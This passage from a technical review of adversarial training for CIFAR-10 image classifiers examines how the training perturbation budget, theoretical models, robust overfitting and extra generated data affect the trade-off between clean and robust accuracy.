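Another experiment suggests that the results at 16/255 depend on how training reaches that budget. In extended adversarial training, a network first trains at 8/255 and then continues at a larger budget for only five epochs. With AWP and a final budget of 16/255, this produced 75.28% clean accuracy, 47.46% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 22.61% under GAMA-PGD at 16/255. All three figures are higher than those for AWP trained at 16/255 throughout. This family of methods can therefore produce networks with better scores than those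 it produced when training used the full budget from the start. Multi-step training can stall at large budgets, and the lower scores from training at 16/255 throughout may be a milder form of the same problem.

### Training slightly above the test budget

Someone who expects attacks at 8/255 might train at 10/255, hoping that the extra margin carries over to test images. One way to judge this choice is to divide the clean accuracy lost by the robust accuracy gained. A ratio of 5 means that clean accuracy falls by five points for each point of robust accuracy gained. The calculation makes sense only if the network, the attack and the test budget stay the same. Lin's series cannot be used to calculate this ratio, because the test budget rises at each step and both accuracies fall.

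Addepalli and colleagues report results for PGD training and ATES at 8/255, 10/255 and 16/255, so we can calculate the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy at each increase. A dash means that robust accuracy fell.

| Method | Change in training budget | Clean points lost | Price at test budget 8/255 | Price at 12/255 | Price at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 to 10/255 | 1.74 | 17.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
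| PGD | 10/255 to 16/255 | 14.45 | – | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| ATES | 8/255 to 10/255 | 3.34 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| ATES | 10/255 to 16/255 | 14.17 | – | 2.8 | 1.7 |

At a test budget of 8/255, the small increase in training budget to 10/255 loses much more clean accuracy than it gains in robust accuracy. PGD training loses 17.4 points of clean accuracy per point of robust accuracy gained, but this ratio is very uncertain because the gain is only 0.10 points, or ten test images. The increase looks far better against stronger attackers: at a test budget of 16/255, PGD training gains more robust accuracy than it loses in clean accuracy. Raising the training budget again, to 16/255, roughly doubles the clean accuracy lost per point of robust accuracy gained at a test budget of 16/255, and lowers robust accuracy at 8/255.

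In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Yifei Wang, Liangchen Li and colleagues (2023) ran a more careful test, raising the budget only late in training. They studied this as a remedy for robust overfitting, in which test robust accuracy slowly falls late in training while training robust accuracy still rises. In their experiments, a PreActResNet-18 trained with PGD at 8/255 peaked at 47.51% under AutoAttack but had fallen to 42.31% by the end of 200 epochs.

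They linked this decline to the drop in learning rate during training, after which the network fits its training images more closely. In their account, it then starts to memorise patterns in the altered images that do not hold for new ones. Using a larger budget after the drop makes those patterns harder to memorise.

Yifei Wang and colleagues tried training budgets of 8/255, 10/255, 12/255 and 16/255 after the change in learning rate, with more attack steps at the larger budgets. All the larger budgets reduced robust overfitting. Training at 12/255 gave the best result, with a network built from a running average of the weights exceeding 57% accuracy under PGD-20 at the usual test budget of 8/255. Robustness declined at 16/255, which agrees with the PGD results of Addepalli and colleagues.

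Their main method, ReBAT, averages the network's weights, reduces the learning rate more gently, and keeps the budget at 8/255. A second version, ReBAT++, also raises the budget late in training. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, repeated the comparison with a late budget of 10/255 and averaged three runs. They also tested RPAT++, their own extension of ReBAT, which encourages the network's output to change evenly as an image moves from its original to its altered form.

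The table below shows the effect, in percentage points, of the larger budget late in training. All AutoAttack results use a budget of 8/255. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest PGD-20 accuracy, and "final" is the network at the end of training.

| Work | Network | Method | Checkpoint | Clean lost | AutoAttack gained | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Liu | PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT | Best | 4.52 | 0.19 | 23.8 |
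| Wang and Liu | PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT | Final | 3.23 | 0.39 | 8.3 |
| Wang and Liu | PreActResNet-18 | RPAT++ | Best | 3.38 | 0.25 | 13.5 |
| Wang and Liu | PreActResNet-18 | RPAT++ | Final | 3.29 | 0.38 | 8.7 |
| Yifei Wang and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT | Best | 3.15 | 0.36 | 8.8 |
| Yifei Wang and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT | Final | 3.06 | 0.17 | 18.0 |
| Yifei Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | ReBAT | Best | 3.60 | 0.02 | 180 |
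| Yifei Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | ReBAT | Final | 3.93 | 0.11 | 35.7 |

In all eight comparisons, a larger training budget raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. The robust gains are tiny, at most 39 test images, and the 180-to-1 ratio of clean accuracy lost to robust accuracy gained comes from a gain of only two images. The clean loss is much steadier, at 3 to 4.5 points. ReBAT at 8/255 already shows almost no robust overfitting, with robust accuracy of 51.13% at its best checkpoint and 51.22% at the end of training, which may explain why a larger budget adds so little.

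PGD-20 overstates the benefit of the larger budget. For the best ReBAT checkpoint, Wang and Liu measured a gain of 1.02 points under PGD-20 but only 0.19 under AutoAttack. The result above 57% for a late budget of 12/255 is also a PGD-20 score, so the gain there may be smaller under AutoAttack too.

Comparisons between papers can easily hide or inflate effects this small. For the best ReBAT checkpoint at 8/255, Yifei Wang and colleagues reported 51.13% under AutoAttack, while Wang and Liu listed 50.72%. The method and type of network were the same, yet the difference of 0.41 points exceeds every gain in the table. Comparing Yifei Wang and colleagues' 51.49% for ReBAT++ with Wang and Liu's 50.72% for ReBAT would double the apparent benefit of the larger budget.

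Differences in the network or the attack can have much larger effects. With PGD-10 training at 8/255, Lin measured a clean accuracy of 85.53% for a WideResNet-34, about five points above the PreActResNet-18, so a larger network could hide the loss of clean accuracy from a larger budget. At 16/255, Lin's robust accuracy of 22.29% is not directly comparable with the 26.73% of Addepalli and colleagues, because the first was measured with AutoAttack and the second with GAMA-PGD. Under PGD-50-10, Lin's network scores 29.34%.

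Wang and Liu advise against the larger late budget for their method. With it, the average of clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy falls from 66.41% to 64.24% for the best ReBAT checkpoint. This average gives the two accuracies equal weight, which does not suit every use. Suppose instead that an attacker with a budget of 8/255 alters a share p of all images. A larger training budget then raises overall accuracy only if p exceeds c/(1 + c), where c is the number of points of clean accuracy lost per point of robust accuracy gained. At 8.3, the lowest value of c in the table, the attacker would have to alter more than 89% of the images.

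## Why robustness can cost accuracy in theory

Researchers disagree about why training at a larger budget lowers clean accuracy. Some have constructed problems in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Others argue that an accurate and robust classifier exists for CIFAR-10, but that training doesn't find it.

### Two Gaussian classes

In the simplest model, each of two equally common classes is a round cloud of points, normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every direction. The centres of the clouds are a distance D apart. The best classifier puts its boundary midway between them, so it gets a point wrong only if random spread has carried the point more than D/2 towards the other centre. The clean error is therefore

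Φ(−D/2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Now suppose an attacker can move every point by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. The most damaging move is straight towards the boundary, and it succeeds for every point that starts within ε of it. The robust error is

Φ((−D + 2ε)/2σ).

For D = 4σ, the clean error is 2.3%, and the robust error rises as follows.

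| Budget ε | Robust error (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.5σ | 6.7 |
| σ | 15.9 |
| 1.5σ | 30.9 |
| 2σ | 50.0 |

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) showed that the midway boundary gives both the lowest clean error and the lowest robust error, provided that the best robust classifier has a continuous boundary. Robust accuracy falls as ε grows, but there is no trade-off, because no other classifier does better on either measure. This holds until ε reaches D/2. Beyond that, the midway boundary is wrong more than half the time under attack, and a constant classifier does better.

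A trade-off does appear in this model if one class is three times as common as the other. The boundary with the lowest clean error then lies nearer the centre of the rarer class, and the boundary with the lowest robust error lies nearer still. With D = 4σ and ε = σ, moving from the first boundary to the second lowers the robust error from 13.4% to 12.7% and raises the clean error from 1.9% to 2.2%. CIFAR-10 has classes of equal size, so this effect cannot explain the much larger losses of clean accuracy there.

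An ℓ∞ attacker has a stronger effect because it can shift every feature by ε at once. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. One feature has mean 2y, sixteen others have mean y/2, and all have a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate classifier uses all seventeen and has a clean error of 0.2%. At ε = 1, the attacker can halve the mean of the strong feature and reverse the means of the sixteen weak ones, which raises the error to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a clean error of 2.3% and a robust error of 15.9%. No linear classifier has a lower robust error against this attacker, so making a linear classifier as robust as possible lowers its clean accuracy by about two points.

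### Reliable and fragile features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a model in which this conflict affects every classifier, linear or not. The label y is again +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals y with probability p, for example 0.95, and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

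With η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the correct sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of 10,000 of them has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift each weak feature until its mean is −ηy, which is its mean for the other class. The average then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

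The derivation of a limit on robust accuracy uses two probabilities. The first, u, is the probability that a classifier predicts the opposite class when the reliable feature and the weak features indicate the same class. The second, v, is the probability that it predicts the class indicated by the reliable feature when the weak features indicate the other class.

On unaltered examples, the weak features point to the correct class. The reliable feature agrees with them with probability p, so

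clean error = pu + (1 − p)v.

After the attack, the weak features point to the wrong class. With probability p the reliable feature is right and disagrees with them, and the classifier is correct if it sides with the reliable feature. With probability 1 − p everything points to the wrong class, and the classifier is correct only if it goes against all of it. Therefore

robust accuracy = pv + (1 − p)u.

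Suppose the clean error is at most δ. Multiplying pu + (1 − p)v ≤ δ by p/(1 − p) gives

pv + p²u/(1 − p) ≤ pδ/(1 − p).

Because p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p. The left side is therefore at least as large as the robust accuracy, which gives the bound of Tsipras and colleagues:

robust accuracy ≤ pδ/(1 − p).

At p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19.

| Clean accuracy of at least (%) | Robust accuracy of at most (%) |
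|---|---|
| 95 | 95 |
| 96 | 76 |
| 97 | 57 |
| 98 | 38 |
| 99 | 19 |
| 100 | 0 |

A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points. More training data would not raise this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

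The budget determines which features are worth using. At ε = 0.01, the average of the weak features still has the correct sign 97.7% of the time under attack, so it is more robust than the reliable feature. This falls to 84.1% at 0.02 and 50% at 0.03. Above a budget of about 0.014, the reliable feature is more robust, but switching to it lowers clean accuracy by almost five points.

Tsipras and colleagues also used PGD to train a small residual network on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The table below gives accuracies as percentages, with each network tested at its training budget.

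| Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard model) | 92.20 | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64 | 69.92 |
| 4/255 | 86.54 | 57.79 |
| 8/255 | 79.57 | 41.93 |

Clean accuracy falls by 2.56 points as epsilon rises from 0 to 2/255, by 3.10 from 2/255 to 4/255, and by 6.97 from 4/255 to 8/255. If all fragile features were equally weak, as in the model, most of the loss would come at a single budget. Features of many different strengths would produce a steady decline like this one, because each increase in epsilon would make some of them useless. Other explanations could produce the same curve, so the curve is only weak support for the model.

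Tsipras and colleagues found more direct evidence in a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens. After ordinary training, the classifier gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, but after adversarial training it used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold set by the perturbation budget. The same check is much harder on CIFAR-10 because a deep network builds its own features from the pixels.

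### The distance between CIFAR-10 classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argued that the conflict in this model does not occur in real image datasets. The paper measured the ℓ∞ distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest was 0.212, or about 54/255. Between test images and training images of a different class, the smallest distance was 0.220, or about 56/255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 could make two images identical only if they were within 16/255 of each other, and even the closest pair was more than three times that far apart.

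From this they proved that a suitable classifier exists. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each input to the nearest class. An unaltered image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A change smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the label stays the same. On the CIFAR-10 training images, an attack at 8/255 leaves an image within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.18 from any other.

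The same argument works for budgets up to about 27/255, half the smallest distance between training images. That includes 16/255 but not 32/255, where the regions around the closest pair overlap. Few pairs may be that close, so the overlap does not mean robust accuracy must be low at 32/255.

This result rules out the explanation that networks lose accuracy at 8/255 because the training set contains nearly identical images with different labels. Yang and colleagues' training results confirm this. Their PGD-trained network correctly classified 99.84% of unaltered training images and about 93% of attacked ones, but only 83.51% and 43.51% of the corresponding test images. A standard model had 93.81% clean test accuracy. The PGD-trained network was close to being both accurate and robust on the training images, but this did not carry over to new ones. Robust overfitting probably explains part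 of the gap between training and test accuracy.

Separation is much weaker evidence that a robust classifier exists for unseen images. Two images are an ℓ∞ distance of at least 54/255 apart if at least one of their 3,072 values differs by that much, which is true of almost any two photographs. The classifier in the proof also needs the distance to every possible image of a class, including images nobody has collected. With only the training set, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier. If a new photograph of a cat were 0.25 from the closest dog and 0.35 from the closest cat, this classifier would call it a dog, even though the classes are well separated.

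Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. They still expect a classifier to be accurate and robust on the test sets, because close pairs from different classes are too rare to appear there. They also object that the two classes in the model of Tsipras and colleagues are not separated, since their normal distributions are unbounded and therefore overlap.

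However, a finite sample from that model would easily pass their test. With 50,000 examples, 10,000 weak features, η = 0.03 and ε = 0.06, even the closest pair from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart in ℓ∞ distance, over 30 times the 0.12 needed to keep their regions from overlapping. This is because the ℓ∞ distance is at least the largest difference among the weak features, and with so many features at least one difference is almost certain to be large. Yet any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this distribution has at most 19% robust accuracy. Distances between collected images therefore cannot show whether CIFAR-10 resembles this model.

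Even when a perfectly robust classifier exists, the data may not be enough to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves a "No Free Robustness" theorem about problems in which the label can be determined either from an arbitrary yes-or-no function of many binary inputs or from the sign of one extra input. A learner can reach perfect clean accuracy using only the extra input, but if an attacker can change its sign, the learner needs the arbitrary function instead. With 30 binary inputs there are about a billion combinations, so 50,000 examples would give the function's value for fewer than 0.005% of them, and the learner could only guess the rest.

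Data can also have both well-separated classes and fragile features without forcing a trade-off. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analysed a two-layer convolutional network on artificial images made of patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature of the class, such as the ears of a cat, and many contain a weak, fragile one that resembles noise. The distance between classes is far larger than the attack budget, and a robust classifier exists. But ordinary training learns mainly the fragile features, because they are spread over more patches, while adversarial training strengthens the robust ones. In this case, the network relies on fragile features because of the training method rather than because the data require it.

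### Too little training data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that adversarial training can raise clean error even when a perfect robust solution exists and every altered example has the correct label. They attribute this to having too few examples to determine the solution. Several solutions then fit the training data, and adding correctly labeled examples can lead training to a less accurate one.

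Their smallest example is a linear model with three unknown weights and no noise. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 0.5), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with the answer 0.5. Many sets of weights fit this point. Choosing the set with the smallest Euclidean length, a common stand-in for the solutions that real training methods tend to find, gives (0, 0, 0.5), where only the first weight is wrong, by 1.

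After we add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1, the smallest weights that fit both points are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was correct, is now off by 0.5. If the first coordinate has variance 1 in new data and the second has variance 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. For these true weights, the extra point increases the error whenever the second coordinate's variance is more than three times the first's.

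The same thing happens when a smooth curve has to follow a staircase. Given a few points, ordinary training fits a straight line that follows the overall slope well. Training with small horizontal shifts of those points forces the curve to be flat around each one, like the true staircase. To fit those flat parts smoothly, the curve bends too much elsewhere and misses the overall slope where points are few. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) notes that with training points along the whole line, the robust solution would be the staircase itself, which has lower error than the straight line.

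If this explanation is right, the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues describe the opposite trend, most clearly on MNIST, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few images and reduced it with many. Both trends could be parts of one curve. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Min and colleagues proved in 2020 that the accuracy gap can first grow with more data and then vanish when attacks are too small to change the true answer. Min and colleagues checked this only in simulations, so it is uncertain whether the curve describes image networks.

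Raghunathan and colleagues also analysed a remedy called robust self-training. A standard model first labels a large set of unlabelled inputs, and a second model trains on altered versions of both the original and the newly labelled inputs. Their proof covers only noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs. In that setting, the second model's clean error is never higher than the first's, and its robust error equals its clean error.

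### Classifiers that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proposed that training might also miss an existing robust classifier because it is more complex than any the trainer considers. In his first example, each of n inputs equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. A linear classifier can predict the label from the sign of the inputs' sum. With n = 22,500, the sum averages 450 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 150, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time.

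An attacker who can change each input by 0.5 can shift this sum by 11,250 and easily reverse it. A classifier that first rounds every input to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes the attack completely and keeps its 99.87% accuracy. Rounding is not a linear operation, so someone who considered only linear classifiers would find a severe trade-off and might wrongly blame the data. For classifiers that add up a chosen subset of the inputs, Nakkiran proved that

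robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1,

where γ is a positive constant that does not depend on n. As the clean error approaches zero, the robust error must approach 100%.

Nakkiran also gives an example with no easy fix like rounding. The label is a very complicated function of a string of bits, and one additional input reveals the label directly. An ordinary classifier can read that input, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier must compute the function itself, which takes time exponential in the number of bits.

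Modern networks are far from simple in this sense, since they fit almost all attacked training images, but they may still not be complex enough to be robust on new images. Training may also produce simple solutions when a complex network could do better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained fully connected networks on artificial two-class data, in which some coordinates separated the classes in a simple pattern and others in a more complex one. When the budget was below the margin of the simple coordinates, adversarially trained networks relied on those alone. When the budget was above that margin, a perfectly robust classifier had to use both kinds of coordinates, but the adversarially trained networks had 50% clean and robust accuracy, no better than guessing.

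### Boundaries with unlimited complexity

An October 2026 result describes what happens when neither complexity nor data is limited. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compared the best robust classifier for two classes with the Bayes classifier, which chooses the more probable class at every point and so has the highest possible clean accuracy. Their measure of geometric accuracy is the Hausdorff distance, which bounds how far a point assigned to a class by one classifier can be from the region that the other assigns to the same class. They proved that, within any bounded region, this distance is at most

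- C₀√ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners;
- C₁ε if the boundary is smooth enough for the norm in use.

The constants C₀ and C₁ do not depend on ε. Examples in the paper indicate that the bounds cannot shrink faster than this as ε approaches zero. The theorem also covers ℓ∞ attacks, under which some shapes with flat sides count as smooth.

In *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Morris and Murray (2024) write robust error as clean error plus ε times a measure of the decision boundary's length, weighted by how much data lies near it. The second term is the boundary error of Zhang and colleagues. Raising ε gives this term more weight, so minimising robust error moves the boundary towards a shorter one, which tends to cut off corners and thin strips even where they help clean accuracy.

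Moving the decision boundary slightly away from the Bayes boundary reduces clean accuracy only a little. The two classes are equally probable on the Bayes boundary and almost equally probable near it, so predicting the less probable class there adds little error. Under the theorem's assumptions, shifting the boundary by a small distance w increases clean error by an amount of order w².

Those assumptions are hard to match to CIFAR-10. Morris and colleagues require continuous probability densities, with data possible at every point. The difference between the classes' densities must also grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The version for finite data also assumes that both classes have a density above some positive constant throughout the domain, so any image could belong to either class. This is almost the opposite of the separated classes that Yang and colleagues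 describe.

The theorem shows that small budgets need not reduce accuracy much in principle, but its bounds also give no usable number at 8/255. In the smooth case, C₁ equals the number of dimensions times another constant, so the bound is 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, times that constant. With pixel values from 0 to 1, no two images are more than 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so the bound is informative only if the constant is below about 0.01. The finite-data version needs a number of samples that grows like ε^(−Cd), with C between 1.5 and 3. For d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, that scaling gives more than 10^6,900 images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

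### Which explanations could apply at 8/255

The equal-Gaussian model can explain why robust accuracy falls at larger test budgets, but not why clean accuracy falls. The other explanations all allow for a loss of clean accuracy but differ on whether it is avoidable.

Human vision is the main evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Raghunathan and colleagues and Nakkiran point out that people recognise images despite small perturbations, so such a classifier must exist. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 90% of CIFAR-10 images still fit their labels after an attack at 8/255. The best network on RobustBench misclassifies more than 26% of test images under attack, so images that no longer fit their labels probably don't explain most of its errors.

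Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a network could be more accurate than people on unaltered images only by using those features, and it would lose that advantage if it were made robust. This version of their argument does not require labels to conflict, so the distances that Yang and colleagues measured do not refute it.

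A shortage of data fits the measurements best, because networks are far more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images. Fragile features can also contribute, because a network that can no longer use them must learn more reliable ones, and 50,000 images may not be enough for that. Limits on complexity are harder to test, since enlarging a network changes both the functions it can represent and the ones training tends to find.

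Adding data is the clearest way to distinguish between these explanations. The gap in clean accuracy between standard and robust networks should shrink towards zero if the shortage of data is the whole cause, but level off above zero if the fragile features have no robust replacement. Raghunathan and colleagues reduced the gap at 8/255 from 7.9 points to 4.6 by adding 500,000 unlabelled images, which is consistent with either outcome.

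## What training data and model size change at 8/255

Training with a larger epsilon or a larger β usually raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. At 8/255, adding training images raises both. A larger network also helps, but mainly when there are enough images to train it.

### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how many examples a learner needs in the earlier model of two Gaussian classes, now in d dimensions with centres at θ and −θ. The entries of θ are about 1 in size, and the noise in each dimension has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4). If σ is not too large, a single example is enough to learn a classifier with a clean error of at most 1%. The classifier uses the example, multiplied by its label, as its estimate of θ.

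One example is still enough against an ℓ∞ attacker if ε is at most ¼d^(−1/4). Between that value and ε = ¼, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d guarantees a robust error of at most 1%. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50%, about the same as guessing.

The proof shows why the number of examples needed grows with ε². After n examples, a learner's estimate of θ has entries of typical size √n/σ, which is small when n is small. An attacker who has seen the same examples can shift every new point by this estimate, towards the other class. If no entry exceeds ε, the shift is within the budget and cancels everything the learner inferred from the examples. The learner therefore needs an estimate too large to cancel, which takes roughly ε²σ² examples, where σ² is proportional to √d.

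In this model, doubling epsilon quadruples the number of examples needed for robust learning. At the largest budgets the theorem covers, robust learning needs on the order of √d times as many examples as ordinary learning. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which would make √d about 55. Neither ratio applies directly to CIFAR-10, because its classes are not spherical Gaussians and its pixel values have a different scale from the entries of θ.

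The amount of training data needed also depends on the type of data. In a second model, where every input is +1 or −1, Schmidt and colleagues showed that rounding the inputs, as in Nakkiran's first example, brings the number of training examples needed back down to one. A similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

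Schmidt and colleagues used PGD to train a CIFAR-10 network that had almost perfect accuracy on attacked training images but only 47% on attacked test images, a gap like the one Yang and colleagues measured. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and other datasets, *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) found that the gap between robust training and test accuracy was already large at 2/255 and widened as epsilon rose to 8/255. The theory predicts this widening, but the result does not test the square.

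### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, coined the term "robust overfitting" for the fall in test robustness late in training. They trained a wide residual network at 8/255 and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error under PGD-10 fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut. It then rose to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs, an 8.2-point drop in robust accuracy, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. The corresponding drop was 6.5 points for TRADES and 2.7 points for training against ℓ2 attacks at 128/255.

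The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training and kept the version of the network with the highest accuracy. For a PreActResNet-18, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%. Choosing the best version on the test set, which would be unfair in a real comparison, gave 46.7%.

Early stopping also accounts for much of the reported advantage of TRADES over PGD training. Zhang and colleagues had reported a robust error of 43.4% for TRADES, using a network from before overfitting set in. Plain PGD training, evaluated at its best checkpoint with the same architecture and attack, reached 42.3%.

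Rice and colleagues tried several standard methods for reducing overfitting, including penalizing large weights, masking a patch of each image and blending pairs of images. None of them matched early stopping when used alone for a full training run. Masking came closest, with a robust error of 48.8%. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent the decline either, and it made the best result worse.

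Robust overfitting grows with the budget. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, trained PreActResNet-18 networks at seven budgets from 0 to 10/255 and tested each at its training budget. Late in training, robust accuracy fell substantially at large budgets but did not fall at small ones. The experiment does not show whether the effect keeps growing at 16/255 or 32/255, where a network may fit even its training images poorly.

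The cause of robust overfitting is still in dispute. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, attributed it to labels that assign full confidence to one class, even when an image lies close to the boundary between classes and its altered versions deserve less confidence. In their account, forcing the network to be certain about these images makes it memorise. Yu and colleagues instead attributed it to the altered images that the network already classifies easily. At 8/255, excluding low-loss images from the training updates removed robust overfitting, while excluding high-loss images did not. The two explanations may overlap, since ignoring images once their loss is low also stops the network from becoming ever more certain about them.

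Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, attribute robust overfitting mainly to the difference between a finite sample and the distribution it came from. They bound robust test loss at ε by a training loss at a slightly larger budget plus an allowance for sampling error. The number of images needed for an informative bound grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Even at the effective dimension of about 26 that they cite for CIFAR-10, 50,000 images would be far too few at budgets like 8/255.

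A network that was too small might also be expected to have low robust accuracy, but several experiments show that networks can fit the existing training set robustly:

- Dong and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one and trained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES at 8/255. It still reached almost 100% accuracy on attacked training images, which it could do only by memorising them.
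- *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* trained networks whose output can never change by more than their input does. After 3,000 epochs, one had almost perfect proven accuracy on the training set against changes of Euclidean length 1, twice the usual ℓ2 budget. Test accuracy was much lower.
- Rice and colleagues trained WideResNets of many widths. Wider networks were generally more robust, but all of them lost robustness late in training.

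Size is therefore not the main limit with 50,000 images. It could become the limit with many more.

### From unlabelled photographs to generated images

In 2019, Carmon and colleagues eased the shortage of training data by adding unlabelled photographs, which a standard model first labelled, as in robust self-training. Rice and colleagues combined 500,000 of these images with early stopping and reached a robust error of 40.2%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint without them. Adding the images was the only treatment they tried that clearly improved on early stopping alone. Severe robust overfitting also disappeared, although robust error varied so much between epochs that it averaged 47.1% at the end of training.

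Later work replaced photographs with images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. Wu and colleagues credit Gowal and colleagues with introducing these models to adversarial training in 2021, and Wang and colleagues with using a better generator in 2023. The comparison by Wu and colleagues gives these percentages at 8/255.

| Work | Network | Generated images | Clean | AutoAttack |
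|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | WRN-28-10 | 100 million | 87.50 | 63.38 |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 88.74 | 66.11 |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 |

Wang and colleagues used fewer images but scored about four to five points higher on both measures. Both projects trained the larger network for the same number of epochs and with the same batch size. Image quality is the most likely reason for the difference, though other training settings may have contributed.

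Wu and colleagues measured the effect of generated images more directly. They trained a ViT-B/2, a vision transformer with 85 million parameters, for 1,000 epochs at 8/255 and varied only the share of training images that came from a diffusion model. They measured robustness with PGD-40, an attack somewhat weaker than AutoAttack.

| Share of generated images | Clean (%) | PGD-40 (%) |
|---|---|---|
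| 0 | 77.16 | 56.85 |
| 0.1 | 88.89 | 62.63 |
| 0.2 | 91.28 | 66.73 |
| 0.4 | 93.00 | 70.01 |
| 0.6 | 93.62 | 72.27 |
| 0.8 | 94.17 | 73.52 |
| 0.9 | 94.40 | 73.77 |
| 1.0 | 94.41 | 73.56 |

Clean and robust accuracy both rise by about 17 points as the share of generated images goes from 0 to 0.9. The first tenth brings 68% of the gain in clean accuracy but only 34% of the gain in robust accuracy, which fits the idea that robust accuracy needs more data. Real photographs are almost unnecessary, since training on generated images alone lowers robust accuracy by only 0.21 points from its peak.

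### How much of the trade-off was a shortage of data

The 17-point rise in clean accuracy can't all be counted as accuracy previously lost to adversarial training, because vision transformers tend to overfit small datasets in ordinary training too. A standard ViT-B/2 would probably also have gained from the extra images, but Wu and colleagues did not train one for comparison. They also used no early stopping. Without generated images, the network was trained on each photograph about 1,000 times, so robust overfitting may have lowered its 56.85% result. Rice and colleagues lost about eight points this way with a different network.

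WideResNets give a better estimate of how much clean accuracy is lost to a shortage of data. Mądry and colleagues lost 7.9 points at 8/255 without extra images. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with 20 million generated images and reached 92.44% clean accuracy. Standard networks of that architecture score between 94.78% and 96.0%, so the gap is now about 2.3 to 3.6 points. On these figures, a shortage of data accounted for between 55% and 70% of the original loss.

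That estimate is probably too high, because the standard networks did not train on generated images and might have improved with them. It also does not show whether the remaining gap is permanent.

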